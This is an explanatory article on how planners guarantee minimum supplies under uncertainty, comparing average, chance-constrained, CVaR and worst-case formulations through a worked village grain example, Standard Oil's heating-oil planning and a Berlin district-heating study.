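# Guaranteed minimums under uncertainty: floors met on average, with a stated probability, or in the worst case

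## What it means to guarantee a minimum when supply is uncertain

A guaranteed minimum, or floor, is an amount of some good, such as grain, water, heating or power, that a planner promises to each person, district or user group. When the planner knows the supply in advance, the promise requires supply to be at least as large as need, and a plan either satisfies this inequality or fails it. But nobody knows next year's harvest or next week's wind, so a plan will satisfy the inequality in some outcomes and fail it in others.

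Two related branches of applied mathematics deal with this problem. Stochastic programming describes the uncertain quantity by probabilities, while robust optimisation uses only a set of values that the quantity may take. The first dates from the 1950s and the second from a 1973 paper, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024). Both can make the promise exact in several ways, which differ greatly in cost and in how much food they leave people in a bad year.

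Suppose a village council promises each of its 1,000 people at least 100 kilograms of grain a year, or 100 tonnes in all. The harvest is equally likely to be 130, 125, 120, 115, 110, 105, 100, 90, 70 or 35 tonnes, with a mean of 100. In seven of these ten cases the harvest is enough on its own, and in the other three it falls short by 10, 30 or 65 tonnes. So "everyone gets at least 100 kilograms" is true in most years and false in some, and the wording of the promise doesn't settle whether that counts as keeping it.

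The council can buy a reserve that supplies $r$ tonnes each year. Nothing carries over from one year to the next, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The required $r$ can be anywhere from 0 to 65 tonnes, depending on how the council interprets its promise.

We write $H$ for the harvest and $G = 100 - H - r$ for need minus supply, which is positive when the village is short and negative when it has grain to spare. The shortfall $[G]_+ = \max\{G, 0\}$ is the amount by which supply falls below the floor, or zero when supply is sufficient. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all outcomes and $\mathbb{P}$ for a probability.

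### Meeting the floor on average

The weakest reading asks only that supply reach 100 tonnes on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[H + r] \ge 100.$$

The mean harvest is already 100, so $r = 0$ is enough. The council buys nothing, and in the worst year the village is 65 tonnes short.

The average can be split into an average surplus and an average shortage, for which *Expected Shortage* (Bricker, 2001) sets out separate functions. The six best harvests leave a total surplus of 105 tonnes and the three worst a total shortage of 105 tonnes, so each averages 10.5 tonnes a year and they cancel in the average. But the surplus from a good year can feed the village in a bad one only if the village can store it, and even with a granary the bad harvest might come first.

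Kuhn and colleagues use the established term "flaw of averages" for the problems caused by replacing an uncertain number with its mean. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* show how severe these problems can be when a plan must meet several requirements, using an example with five decisions and ten random constraints. The plan found by setting every random coefficient to its mean met all ten constraints together in about 3% of 10,000 fresh samples.

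### Capping the average shortfall

An obvious repair is to stop surpluses from counting. The council sets a limit $b$ on the average shortfall:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[[100 - H - r]_+\big] \le b.$$

With no reserve, the average shortfall is 10.5 tonnes. Suppose the council wants to reduce it to 5, a cut of 5.5 tonnes. The village would use the first 10 tonnes of a reserve in three years out of ten, the next 20 in two years out of ten, and the 35 after that in one. The first 10 tonnes therefore reduce the average shortfall by 3 tonnes, and another 12.5 tonnes, used in two years out of ten, reduce it by the remaining 2.5. With this reserve of 22.5 tonnes, the village is still short by 7.5 tonnes when the harvest is 70 and by 42.5 when it is 35.

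That layer-by-layer count is an instance of a general identity,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[[G]_+\big] = \int_0^\infty \mathbb{P}(G > u)\, du,$$

which Klein Haneveld, Streutker and van der Vlerk (2009) use in *An ALM model for pension funds using integrated chance constraints*. The average shortfall adds up the probabilities of being short by more than $u$, over every depth $u$. Hence their name for the cap, an "integrated chance constraint". (They also call the capped quantity "expected shortfall", a term that in finance usually means something else, the CVaR defined below.)

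They studied the Dutch pension system, where a natural rule is that the probability of a fund's assets falling below 105% of its liabilities within a year should be at most 5%. This rule ignores how far below 105% the assets fall, which they considered obviously relevant for a pension fund. They acknowledged that limiting the average shortage instead has a drawback, because managers have a feel for "95% reliable", a number without units, but much less for the right average shortage in euros. The same difficulty arises when the shortage is measured in tonnes of grain.

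The cap on the average shortfall also doesn't distinguish frequent small shortfalls from rare severe ones. A limit of 5 tonnes a year on average allows a shortfall of 5 tonnes every year, which is a nuisance, or no grain at all from any source one year in twenty, which is a famine.

### The chance constraint

A chance constraint requires the floor to hold with at least a stated probability, the reliability level $1 - \varepsilon$:

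$$\mathbb{P}(H + r \ge 100) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Charnes, Cooper and Symonds brought the idea into planning in 1958. With a reliability level of 90%, the village must have enough in nine harvests out of ten, so it can ignore the worst harvest but must cover the second worst. The second-worst harvest was 70 tonnes, so $r = 30$.

With only the harvest uncertain, the constraint boils down to a single number. Elçi, Noyan and Bülbül (2018), in *Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programming under Variable Reliability Levels*, write such constraints in quantile form: find the level that the random need stays under with the required probability, and supply at least that much. The finance name for this quantile is value at risk, or VaR:

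$$\text{VaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(G) = \min\{s : \mathbb{P}(G \le s) \ge 1 - \varepsilon\}.$$

Before any reserve, $\text{VaR}_{90\%}$ of need minus harvest is 30 tonnes, which is the amount the council has to buy. A chance constraint on the floor is equivalent to the condition $\text{VaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(G) \le 0$.

If the worst harvest were 0 tonnes instead of 35, the required reserve would still be 30 tonnes, because the council has promised nothing about the tenth year. A total crop failure one year in ten is therefore compatible with the guarantee. With the original worst harvest of 35 tonnes, raising the reliability level from 90% to 91% increases the reserve from 30 to 65 tonnes, because the reserve must then cover all ten equally likely harvests instead of nine. A longer list of outcomes would smooth out this jump, but a very high reliability level always depends on the rarest events,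 which the planner knows least about. According to Stanford's slides, a level of 99.9% is meaningless unless one is sure about the tails of the distribution.

A reliability level also needs an "of what". An individual chance constraint sets a probability for each floor separately, and a joint chance constraint sets the probability that all the floors hold at once:

$$\mathbb{P}(G_j \le 0) \ge 1 - \varepsilon_j \ \text{ for each } j, \qquad \text{against} \qquad \mathbb{P}(G_j \le 0 \text{ for all } j) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

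The index $j$ can run over places. If the village has a neighbour with the same ten harvests and the same 30-tonne reserve, each is short one year in ten. Both have enough in 90% of years if their bad years coincide, but in only 80% if they never do. The index can also run over time. *Chance-constrained optimal inflow control in hyperbolic supply systems with uncertain demand* (Göttlich, Kolb and Lux, 2021) compares meeting demand in energy networks with a given probability at each moment and meeting it with that probability over a whole interval. These requirements can be very different. If a supplier is 98% reliable on each day and failures are independent from day to day, the probability of a full year without a failure is about 0.06%.

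Elçi and colleagues relay the rule of thumb that planners should use a joint constraint when the separate requirements together describe one goal, and individual constraints when they describe different goals. Individual constraints also let the planner set a higher reliability level for the more critical place.

Joint constraints are much harder to compute with, so planners often use a shortcut based on Bonferroni's inequality, which splits the permitted failure probability among the floors. To meet both villages' floors with 90% probability, each village has to meet its own with 95%. With ten equally likely harvests, that means covering all ten, or 65 tonnes apiece. This is safe whatever the pattern of bad years, but it is wasteful if they coincide, because 30 tonnes apiece would then be enough. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) notes that the bound does not account for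 dependence between the floors.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) puts the depth of bad outcomes back in. It is the average outcome within the worst stated share $\varepsilon$ of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, turned it into something a computer can minimise easily. In its usual form the formula is

$$\text{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(Z) = \min_{\beta}\Big\{\beta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[[Z - \beta]_+\big]\Big\},$$

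where $Z$ is any quantity of which large values are bad.

Here $\beta$ is a trial threshold. Raising it by one tonne adds one tonne to the first term and takes $\mathbb{P}(Z > \beta)/\varepsilon$ tonnes off the second. The two effects balance when $\mathbb{P}(Z > \beta) = \varepsilon$, which makes $\beta$ the value at risk. The formula then gives $\beta$ plus the average excess over $\beta$ in the worst share $\varepsilon$ of cases, which equals the average of $Z$ over those cases.

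When the village has no reserve and $\varepsilon = 20\%$, the two worst of the ten years count. They fall short by 65 and 30 tonnes, an average of 47.5. With $\beta = 10$, the excesses over the threshold are 55 and 20 tonnes, which average 7.5 over all ten years, so the formula also gives $10 + 7.5/0.2 = 47.5$. Any $\beta$ between 10 and 30 gives the same answer, but $\beta = 0$ gives 52.5, which is too high.

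When the stated share ends partway through an outcome's probability, only the part inside the share counts. The worst 15% of years includes the full probability of the 35-tonne harvest and half that of the 70-tonne harvest, so the CVaR is $(0.10 \times 65 + 0.05 \times 30)/0.15$, or about 53 tonnes. Such splits are common in lists of scenarios, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to cover them.

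Suppose the council now requires the CVaR of the shortfall, meaning its average over the worst 20% of years, to be at most 10 tonnes. The two bad years can then fall short by at most 20 tonnes in total. A reserve of 45 tonnes raises the 70-tonne harvest to 115, which is enough, and the 35-tonne harvest to 80, which is 20 short. The average shortfall is then exactly 10 tonnes, so the smallest reserve that meets the requirement is $r = 45$.

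This limit implies a chance constraint. No year outside the worst fifth can have a bigger shortfall than the average of the worst fifth, so the village is short by at most 10 tonnes in at least 80% of years. But within the worst fifth, the limit applies only to the average. A total loss of supply one year in fifty would still pass if the other bad years had no shortfall, because 100 tonnes × 2% / 20% = 10 tonnes. The council can narrow the tail to catch rarer disasters, but with few scenarios it soon runs out of data. Over ten harvests, the worst 10% is one harvest. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* states more generally that once $\varepsilon$ times the number of scenarios is 1 or less, the CVaR computed from the sample is the largest violation in the sample and guarantees nothing about outcomes outside it.

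### The worst case, within a set

The strictest promise is to meet the floor for every harvest in a stated uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$H + r \ge 100 \quad \text{for all } H \in \mathcal{U}.$$

If $\mathcal{U}$ contains the ten listed harvests, or every harvest between 35 and 130, the council needs $r = 65$ to ensure that no one goes short.

One year the harvest is only 20 tonnes. The village has 85 tonnes, 15 short of what it needs, but the council has not broken its guarantee because the plan didn't cover a harvest that small. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) list this among the method's basic assumptions in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*: the decision maker is responsible for the consequences if and only if the data fall inside the set. "Worst case" therefore means the worst case included in the set. Adding a harvest of 20 tonnes to the set raises the reserve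 to 80 tonnes, and adding a harvest of zero raises it to 100, enough to feed the village without planting anything.

| What the council requires | Reserve (t) | Years short, out of ten | Average shortfall (t) | Shortfall in the worst listed year (t) | Shortfall if the harvest is 20 (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor met on average | 0 | 3 | 10.5 | 65 | 80 |
| Average shortfall at most 5 | 22.5 | 2 | 5 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
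| Floor met with 90% probability | 30 | 1 | 3.5 | 35 | 50 |
| CVaR of shortfall, worst 20%, at most 10 | 45 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 35 |
| Floor met for every listed harvest | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The order of the rows depends on the limits the council set, so it is not a ranking of the methods. If the council had capped the average shortfall at 1 tonne instead of 5, it would have needed 55 tonnes, more than in the CVaR row. With an 80% chance constraint, it would have needed only 10 tonnes.

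The worst-case reading doesn't take probability into account. The reserve is 65 tonnes whether the 35-tonne harvest comes once in ten years or once in a thousand. Kuhn and colleagues give this equal treatment of every outcome in the set as the main reason robust plans can be too cautious to be practical. Much of the later work in the field consists of better-shaped sets, such as ones that don't let everything go wrong at once.

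Covering every possible outcome is sometimes impossible. Göttlich and colleagues model energy demand with a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so no finite supply could always meet it. They give this kind of infeasibility as a reason to guarantee supply only with a stated probability. *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2025) distinguishes constraints by the consequences of violating them. If a constraint must never fail, the uncertainty set has to include everything that can occur. Limited violations are acceptable for softer constraints, such as those on renewable supply, as long as there is a backup such as the grid.

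The guarantee also depends on where the set of harvests comes from. If the ten harvests are ten years of records rather than all possible harvests, the chance that ten independent years all missed the true worst tenth is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%. In that case, even the 65-tonne reserve that covers the worst recorded harvest falls short of 90% reliability. The council would need 44 years of records to push this risk below 1%. Plans with more decisions need far more data. For a plan with 200 decisions and a reliability level of 99%, Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, calculate that a standard bound requires 285,063 sampled outcomes.

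### When the probabilities are in doubt, and when the planner can still act

Every formulation except the last relied on the ten harvests being equally likely. A distributionally robust constraint relaxes that. It has to hold for every probability distribution in a stated family $\mathcal{F}$, and for a chance constraint it reads

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{F}} P(H + r < 100) \le \varepsilon.$$

The family might contain all distributions with a given mean and variance, or all those close to the historical record. Suppose the village council trusts the list of harvests but thinks that any one of them might have a probability as high as 15%. The 35-tonne harvest alone could then occur 15% of the time, so a reserve of 30 tonnes no longer gives 90% reliability, and the council again needs 65 tonnes.

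A cap on CVaR is also a constraint of this kind. The CVaR over the worst 20% of years equals the highest average shortfall one can get by reweighting the ten harvests so that none has more than five times its stated probability. That reweighting puts half the weight on 35 tonnes and half on 70. Kuhn and colleagues describe the general result that a broad class of risk measures can be written as worst-case averages over a set of distributions. A council that caps the CVaR therefore also protects itself against having the probabilities somewhat wrong, but not against a harvest missing from the list.

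So far the council has bought its reserve before the harvest and done nothing afterwards. Recourse is whatever it can still do once it knows the harvest, such as shipping in grain or cutting supply to some users. Gorissen and colleagues call decisions made before the outcome is known "here and now" and those made after it "wait and see". If the village can always buy 20 tonnes from a neighbour after a poor harvest, the worst-case reserve drops from 65 tonnes to 45. The smaller reserve is enough only if the neighbour has that grain to sell in the same bad year.

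Chance constraints are awkward to combine with recourse. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2021) describes a basic two-stage model in which the planner chooses second-stage actions only for the outcomes in which the constraint must hold. The planner ignores the other outcomes, even though those are the ones in which people go hungry. Later models add recovery decisions for those outcomes.

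When the floor can't be met for everyone, someone has to apply a rationing rule, a form of recourse that decides who is cut and by how much. With 35 tonnes missing, each of the 1,000 villagers could get 65 kilograms, or 650 of them could get the full 100 and 350 nothing. The formulas so far give the same result in both cases because they use only the village total. To distinguish between them, the council would have to set a separate floor for each household.

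### Why a CVaR limit of zero implies the chance constraint

Planners who want a chance constraint often impose a CVaR constraint in its place. The substitution is safe. If the CVaR of need minus supply is at most zero,

$$\text{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(G) \le 0,$$

then the floor holds with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The short argument is that the average of the worst cases can't be better than the threshold where they begin, so CVaR is never below VaR, and $\text{VaR}_{1-\varepsilon}(G) \le 0$ is the chance constraint.

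The longer argument, which follows Nemirovski and Shapiro, shows where the slack comes from. If the CVaR is at most zero, some $\beta$ satisfies $\beta + \mathbb{E}[[G-\beta]_+]/\varepsilon \le 0$. The second term is never negative, so $\beta$ can't be positive. If $\beta = 0$, the average shortfall is zero and the village is never short. Otherwise write $\beta = -t$ with $t > 0$, and the condition becomes

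$$\mathbb{E}\big[[G + t]_+\big] \le \varepsilon t.$$

In any outcome with a shortage, $G$ is positive and $[G+t]_+$ is larger than $t$, so the left-hand side is at least $t$ times the probability of a shortage. Dividing by $t$ shows that this probability is at most $\varepsilon$.

The CVaR version can require a much larger reserve than the stated probability does. For 80% reliability the village needs a reserve of 10 tonnes, but the CVaR version needs 47.5, because the two worst years, which lack 65 and 30 tonnes, must break even on average. At 90% the reserves are 30 and 65 tonnes. The CVaR limit applies to need minus supply, so a surplus in one of the worst years can offset a shortage in another. With 47.5 tonnes in reserve, the worst year is 17.5 tonnes short and the second worst has 17.5 tonnes to spare, so the flaw of averages still applies to a small degree within the worst years. If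 the council instead set a limit of zero on the CVaR of the shortfall, surpluses would not count, no listed year could be short, and the reserve would be 65 tonnes.

People accept the extra caution mostly to get convexity, which chance constraints often lack. A set of plans is convex if any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. When both the set and the cost are convex, a solver can improve a plan step by step without getting stuck at one that is only locally best.

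Suppose the village can buy two insurance contracts in place of a reserve. Contract A delivers grain only when the harvest is 90 tonnes, and contract B only when it is 70. The council wants 80% reliability, so it must bring one of the three bad years up to the minimum. Either ten tonnes of A or thirty tonnes of B would be enough. But if the village buys half of each, five tonnes of A and fifteen of B, it has 95 tonnes in one year and 85 in the other. Both are below the minimum, so reliability stays at 70%.

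This can happen even when the contracts are certain. In a nine-scenario example in Küçükyavuz and Jiang, only the two needs are random, and the planner must meet both at once with probability at least 0.6. One plan does so with probability 0.66 and another with 0.70, but for the plan halfway between them the probability is only 0.46. Finding the best plan under chance constraints is also NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly. These difficulties don't arise in some problems, including many with normally distributed needs and the village's single reserve, where any $r$ of 30 or more is fine.

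CVaR avoids the difficulty because it uses the size of the gap, while the chance constraint uses only whether the minimum is met. When the gap is linear in the plan, the gap of a blended plan in any given year is the blend of the two gaps. Its excess over a threshold is then at most the blend of the two excesses. Averaging over years preserves that inequality, and so does minimising over $\beta$, since the expression is convex in the plan and $\beta$ together. The blend's CVaR is therefore at most the blend of the two CVaRs. With a finite list of scenarios, the problem becomes a linear program with one extra variable per scenario, which ordinary software can solve at large scale. Nemirovski and Shapiro showed that CVaR is the tightest of the approximations that replace the chance constraint's yes-or-no count with a convex function.

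The CVaR approximation is the tightest of its kind, but it still left the village holding 47.5 tonnes where 10 would do, and researchers are still trying to reduce that excess. Jiang and Chen (2026) observe in *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* that multiplying the gap in any one scenario by a positive number changes the CVaR but not the chance constraint, which depends only on the gap's sign. One can therefore choose multipliers that tighten the approximation.

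At 75% reliability, the village needs a reserve of 10 tonnes, but the plain CVaR version requires 40. With a reserve of 11, the 90-tonne harvest leaves a surplus of 1 tonne. If that surplus is multiplied by 146 and the surpluses of the better years are scaled up to at least 146 tonnes, the 11-tonne reserve passes the CVaR test. Jiang and Chen prove that, under fairly mild conditions, suitable multipliers recover the true optimum of the chance-constrained problem. They also prove that finding the best multipliers is NP-hard, so in practice they use heuristics to search for good ones.

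## Heating homes: the first chance-constrained plans and a comparison with CVaR

Chance constraints began as a way to plan heating oil production. In the 1950s, Standard Oil of New Jersey had to decide how much heating oil to make and store before knowing how cold the winter would be. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) lists the other complications: several refineries shared the work, refining heating oil also yielded other products, storage was limited, and the company had to keep minimum supplies on hand.

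The team started with a worst-case model. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that they treated the problem as a game in which nature chooses, within limits, the weather that most damages the plan. They dropped this model partly because the "clairvoyant malevolence" it assumes seemed a poor description of weather.

The other reason was that the company couldn't always keep its promise. As the main supplier of a product of national importance, it had a policy of meeting all demand. But the team could easily describe winters in which it would fail to do so, and they found that this had already happened several times. Each time, relieving the crisis required extraordinary measures outside the company's control. So the team looked for a way to write the policy as a rule that holds almost always, and the result was the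 chance constraint.

They don't say who ran short of oil in those winters or what the measures were. The model leaves this out too, which they saw as an advantage because the exceptional situations are "locked up implicitly in the problem" and the planner needn't know them in advance. They also proved that, under some technical conditions, one can recast the problem as choosing the set of outcomes in which the constraint will hold. Among the sets with the required probability, the best is the one with the lowest expected cost. The plan therefore excludes the outcomes that are most expensive to cover. With a single product and a single market, those are the coldest winters, when being without oil is worst.

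### From a probability to a quantity of oil

A chance constraint is useful to a refinery only if someone can turn it into a number of barrels. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, studied when a planner can replace the whole problem by one with no random elements left in it. The simplest case is a single demand $D$ that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The supply $x$ has to satisfy

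$$\mathbb{P}(D \le x) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Subtracting the mean from $D$ and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that such a variable is at most $u$, the constraint becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

Since $\Phi$ is increasing, this holds exactly when $(x-\mu)/\sigma$ is at least $z_{1-\varepsilon}$, the value at which $\Phi$ reaches $1-\varepsilon$. So the constraint is equivalent to

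$$x \ge \mu + z_{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma.$$

Suppose that winter demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 15. For 95% reliability, $z$ is 1.645 and the company needs a supply of 124.7. For 99%, $z$ is 2.326 and the supply is 134.9, and for 99.9%, $z$ is 3.090 and the supply is 146.4. Reducing the chance of a shortage from one winter in 20 to one in 1,000 takes only 17% more oil.

The average gap in the winters that run short also falls, from 6.3 at 95% reliability to 4.2 at 99.9%. This drop comes from the shape of the bell curve, and the constraint itself does not require it.

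Charnes and Cooper (1959) generalized the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. Their planner chooses a decision rule, a formula that sets the next decision based on what has happened so far. They first find the best probability distributions, then find rules that come as close to those distributions as possible.

A rule that adjusts production to past demand can lower the average amount produced. Suppose that December and January demand are independent, each with mean 100 and standard deviation 15, and that the company wants a 95% probability of having enough oil for the two months together. If it fixes all production in advance, it must produce 234.9, because total demand has a standard deviation of 21.2. If it instead makes enough in January to replace whatever December used, only January's demand is still uncertain, and average production drops to 224.7.

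The replacement rule also spreads the risk differently. Under the fixed plan, a December demand of 130 leaves 104.9 for January, which has only a 63% chance of being enough. The plan is 95% reliable over all winters, but much less reliable after a cold December. Under the replacement rule, the probability is 95% whatever December was like. The 1972 account calls a requirement over all winters a total probability constraint, and one that must hold after any given December a conditional probability constraint.

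None of this puts a value on being cold. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) compares chance constraints with recourse models, which include the actions and costs that follow a shortage, and concludes that chance constraints are seriously deficient as a modelling technique. Its argument turns on a distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, which a single demand is enough to illustrate. If a unit of oil costs $c$ and a unit of unmet demand does harm worth $p$, the total $cx + p\,\mathbb{E}[[D-x]_+]$ is lowest when

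$$\mathbb{P}(D > x) = \frac{c}{p},$$

because one more unit always costs $c$ and saves $p$ only if demand exceeds $x$. A 95% chance constraint therefore leads to the same supply as valuing unmet demand at 20 times the cost of oil, and a 99.9% constraint to the same supply as valuing it at 1,000 times. The two models agree on the quantity. But with the recourse model someone has to state how bad a shortage is, and if the price of oil doubles the best reliability falls to 90%, while the chance constraint stays at 95% unless someone thinks to change it.

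### Prékopa and dependent demands

If December and January each have their own 95% constraint and a supply of 124.7, supply meets demand in both months in about 90% of winters when the two months' demands are independent, and in 95% when they rise and fall together. A joint 95% constraint on the whole season requires a supply of 129.3 in each month if the demands are independent, and 124.7 if they rise and fall together. Real winters lie between these two cases, since a cold spell can run from one month into the next.

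Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, had already studied such constraints, including the case of independent random needs. The Hungarian mathematician András Prékopa extended the theory to dependent ones around 1970. Prékopa's central result concerns log-concave distributions, meaning those whose density $f$ satisfies, at the midpoint of any two points $u$ and $v$,

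$$f\!\left(\tfrac{u+v}{2}\right) \ge \sqrt{f(u)\,f(v)},$$

with a similar inequality for every other blend. Prékopa proved that the joint probability $F(x)$ of meeting all the demands with supplies $x$ then satisfies the same inequality. If two plans $x$ and $y$ both reach the required probability $p$, so does the plan halfway between them:

$$F\!\left(\tfrac{x+y}{2}\right) \ge \sqrt{F(x)\,F(y)} \ge \sqrt{p \cdot p} = p.$$

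This rules out the problem in Küçükyavuz and Jiang's nine-scenario example, where the plan halfway between two acceptable plans was unacceptable. Normally distributed demands qualify whatever their correlations, so a planner can account for the clustering of cold months and still have a convex problem. Calculating $F$ for many dependent demands is still laborious.

### Berlin's district heating

District heating plants heat water centrally and pipe it to buildings. The operator has to decide in advance which boilers, heat pumps and combined heat and power plants will run in each period, and these on/off choices make the problem hard even when demand is known. In *Risk-Aware Unit Commitment in District Heating Networks*, Buchholz, Zittel and Koch (2026) solved this problem with a chance constraint and with CVaR on the same five networks. One was the East Berlin part of the city's system, in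 eight-hour steps, and the other four were synthetic, in four-hour steps.

They started from forecasts, which for Berlin came from the utility BEW, and fitted a statistical model with a trend and yearly, weekly and daily cycles. The model uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of demand is normally distributed, so high peaks are more likely than equally large dips. They drew 1,000 equally likely scenarios from the model, each a complete path of demand over time.

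In the chance-constrained version, each time step has its own constraint. The schedule fixes the heat supply for that step beforehand and only demand is random, so the constraint reduces to a quantile, as it did for the village's single reserve. At 95% reliability, the supply must be at least the 950th smallest of the 1,000 demands. The solver can therefore replace the forecast in the original problem with this quantile and treat demand as certain. The quantile plays the same role as $\mu + z\sigma$, but it comes from ranking the demands instead of assuming a normal distribution.

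The shortcut works because the constraints are individual, so the 50 scenarios left uncovered in one step can differ from the 50 left uncovered in the next. Under a joint constraint, the same scenarios would have to be left out throughout, and the solver would have to search for the best set. Buchholz and colleagues leave joint constraints over the whole period to future work.

The CVaR version has no required minimum. It adds up the unmet heat in each scenario over the whole period, multiplies it by a price, and averages the result over the worst 5% of scenarios. It then minimises operating cost plus $\lambda$ times that average, where $\lambda$ is a weight the operator chooses. They set the price of unmet heat at 1.5 times the highest marginal cost of producing heat. To compare the two versions, they tested the finished schedules on 1,000 new scenarios and recorded the average shortfall.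 For East Berlin they found:

| Version | Setting | Operating cost (million €) | Average unmet heat (MWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | $\lambda = 0$ | 92.4 | 5,524,384 |
| CVaR | $\lambda = 1$ | 92.4 | 5,516,393 |
| CVaR | $\lambda = 3$ | 106.4 | 4,906,522 |
| CVaR | $\lambda = 10$ | 303.1 | 565,886 |
| Chance constraint | 80% | 531.7 | 178,886 |
| Chance constraint | 90% | 983.2 | 93,201 |
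| Chance constraint | 95% | 1,832.7 | 67,587 |
| Chance constraint | above 97% | no possible schedule | |

Raising reliability from 80% to 95% more than triples the cost and removes 62% of the unmet heat. Avoiding a megawatt-hour of unmet heat costs about six times as much between 90% and 95% as between 80% and 90%. Above 97% the plants can't produce enough, which Buchholz and colleagues take as a sign that higher reliability would require new capacity rather than a better schedule. Standard Oil had been in the same position with its coldest winters.

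The price of unmet heat matters just as much. At $\lambda = 1$ the schedule hardly changed, so paying the penalty was still cheaper in the model than heating the homes. On one synthetic network with $\lambda = 0$, the operating cost was minus €6.8 million, meaning the operator would have made money by leaving customers without heat.

Buchholz and colleagues conclude that neither method dominates, because CVaR gave the cheaper, riskier schedules and the chance constraint gave the more expensive, more reliable ones. I would put less weight on this conclusion, since it depends on which settings they tested. They tried no $\lambda$ above 10 and no reliability level below 80%, so no CVaR schedule matches a chance-constrained one in cost or in unmet heat, and the table can't show which method does better for a given budget.

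The cost estimates may also be too high. The model fixes the output of every plant in advance, so a 95% schedule produces enough heat for a 1-in-20 demand in every step, including mild ones, when a real operator would turn some boilers down. Buchholz and colleagues plan a two-stage version that fixes only the on/off decisions in advance.

Here the chance-constrained problem is easier to solve than the CVaR problem, whereas in the previous section ordinary software could handle CVaR and the chance constraint was harder. The chance-constrained problem is no bigger than the original, and solving it for Berlin took between 5 and 142 minutes. The CVaR problem has extra variables for every scenario and every step. For Berlin at $\lambda = 3$ and $\lambda = 10$, the solver reached the 24-hour limit before finishing, though it was within about 1% of the optimum.

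A reliability of 95% in each step means an average of 438 hours a year with too little heat, or about 18 days. The individual constraints allow these hours to be scattered over the year or to come in one long stretch. Because the reliability level is the same in every step, a shortage in July counts as much as one in January. The chance-constrained version has no variable for unmet heat. The CVaR version has one, but it sums unmet heat over the whole period before identifying the worst scenarios, so 100 MWh missing on one freezing night counts the same as 1 MWh missing on each of 100 nights. Both versions balance total supply against total demand, so whoever runs the network that day has to decide which buildings go without.

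The figures give some indication of how deep the shortages are. When reliability rises from 80% to 95%, the time spent short falls to a quarter of its earlier level, but unmet heat in Berlin falls only to 38%. Berlin's average gap in a short period must therefore be about half as large again at 95% as at 80%. On the first synthetic network, the average gap shrinks by about 9%. Higher reliability made Berlin's shortages rarer but deeper, the opposite of the bell-curve example. This suggests that the Berlin scenarios have a long upper tail of demand. If that tail is longer than the tail of real demand, the study overstates both the cost of reliability and how soon the network runs out of capacity.

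### What the last fraction of a percent costs

Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, ask how much more supply capacity an electricity distributor needs to halve the probability of cutting customers off, say from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. They prove that as the permitted failure probability $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the lowest possible cost $v_\varepsilon$ follows

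$$v_\varepsilon \sim v^* s_\varepsilon^{\,r},$$

where $v^*$ and $r$ are constants and $s_\varepsilon$ grows without limit. When the task is to supply enough for uncertain demands, $r$ is 1. The growth rate $s_\varepsilon$ depends on how fast the probability of extreme demand dies away, and for a single demand one can read it off directly. If the probability of exceeding $t$ falls like $e^{-t^\gamma}$, a light tail, the required supply grows like $(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{1/\gamma}$, which is very slow. If it falls like $t^{-\gamma}$, a heavy tail, the supply grows like $\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma}$, so each tenfold cut in the failure probability multiplies it by the same factor.

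The next table gives the supply needed for demand distributions of different shapes, all with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as before. In the power-law row, the probability that demand exceeds $t$ is $(87.1/t)^{7.74}$ for any $t$ above 87.1.

| Distribution of demand | 95% | 99% | 99.9% | Average gap when short, at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 124.7 | 134.9 | 146.4 | 4.2 |
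| Lognormal | 126.4 | 139.9 | 156.8 | 6.7 |
| Power law | 128.2 | 157.9 | 212.6 | 31.5 |
| Any with this mean and standard deviation | 165.4 | 249.2 | 574.1 | depends on the shape |

At 95% the first three rows are within 4 units of each other, and a planner with data from a few decades of winters could hardly tell them apart. At 99.9% the power law requires 45% more supply than the normal distribution. Halving the failure probability from there requires 2% more supply under the normal distribution and 9% more under the power law. The people left short are also much worse off under the power law, where the average gap is more than seven times as large and grows as reliability rises. Buchholz and colleagues' Berlin model uses the lognormal distribution, which falls between Deo and Murthy's two classes, so the formulas for those classes don't cover it directly.

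When there are many demands, the growth rate depends on the tails of the individual demands and not on how they move together. This helps planners, who rarely have enough data on joint extremes. Dependence of the kind Prékopa studied still changes the cost, but only by a bounded factor.

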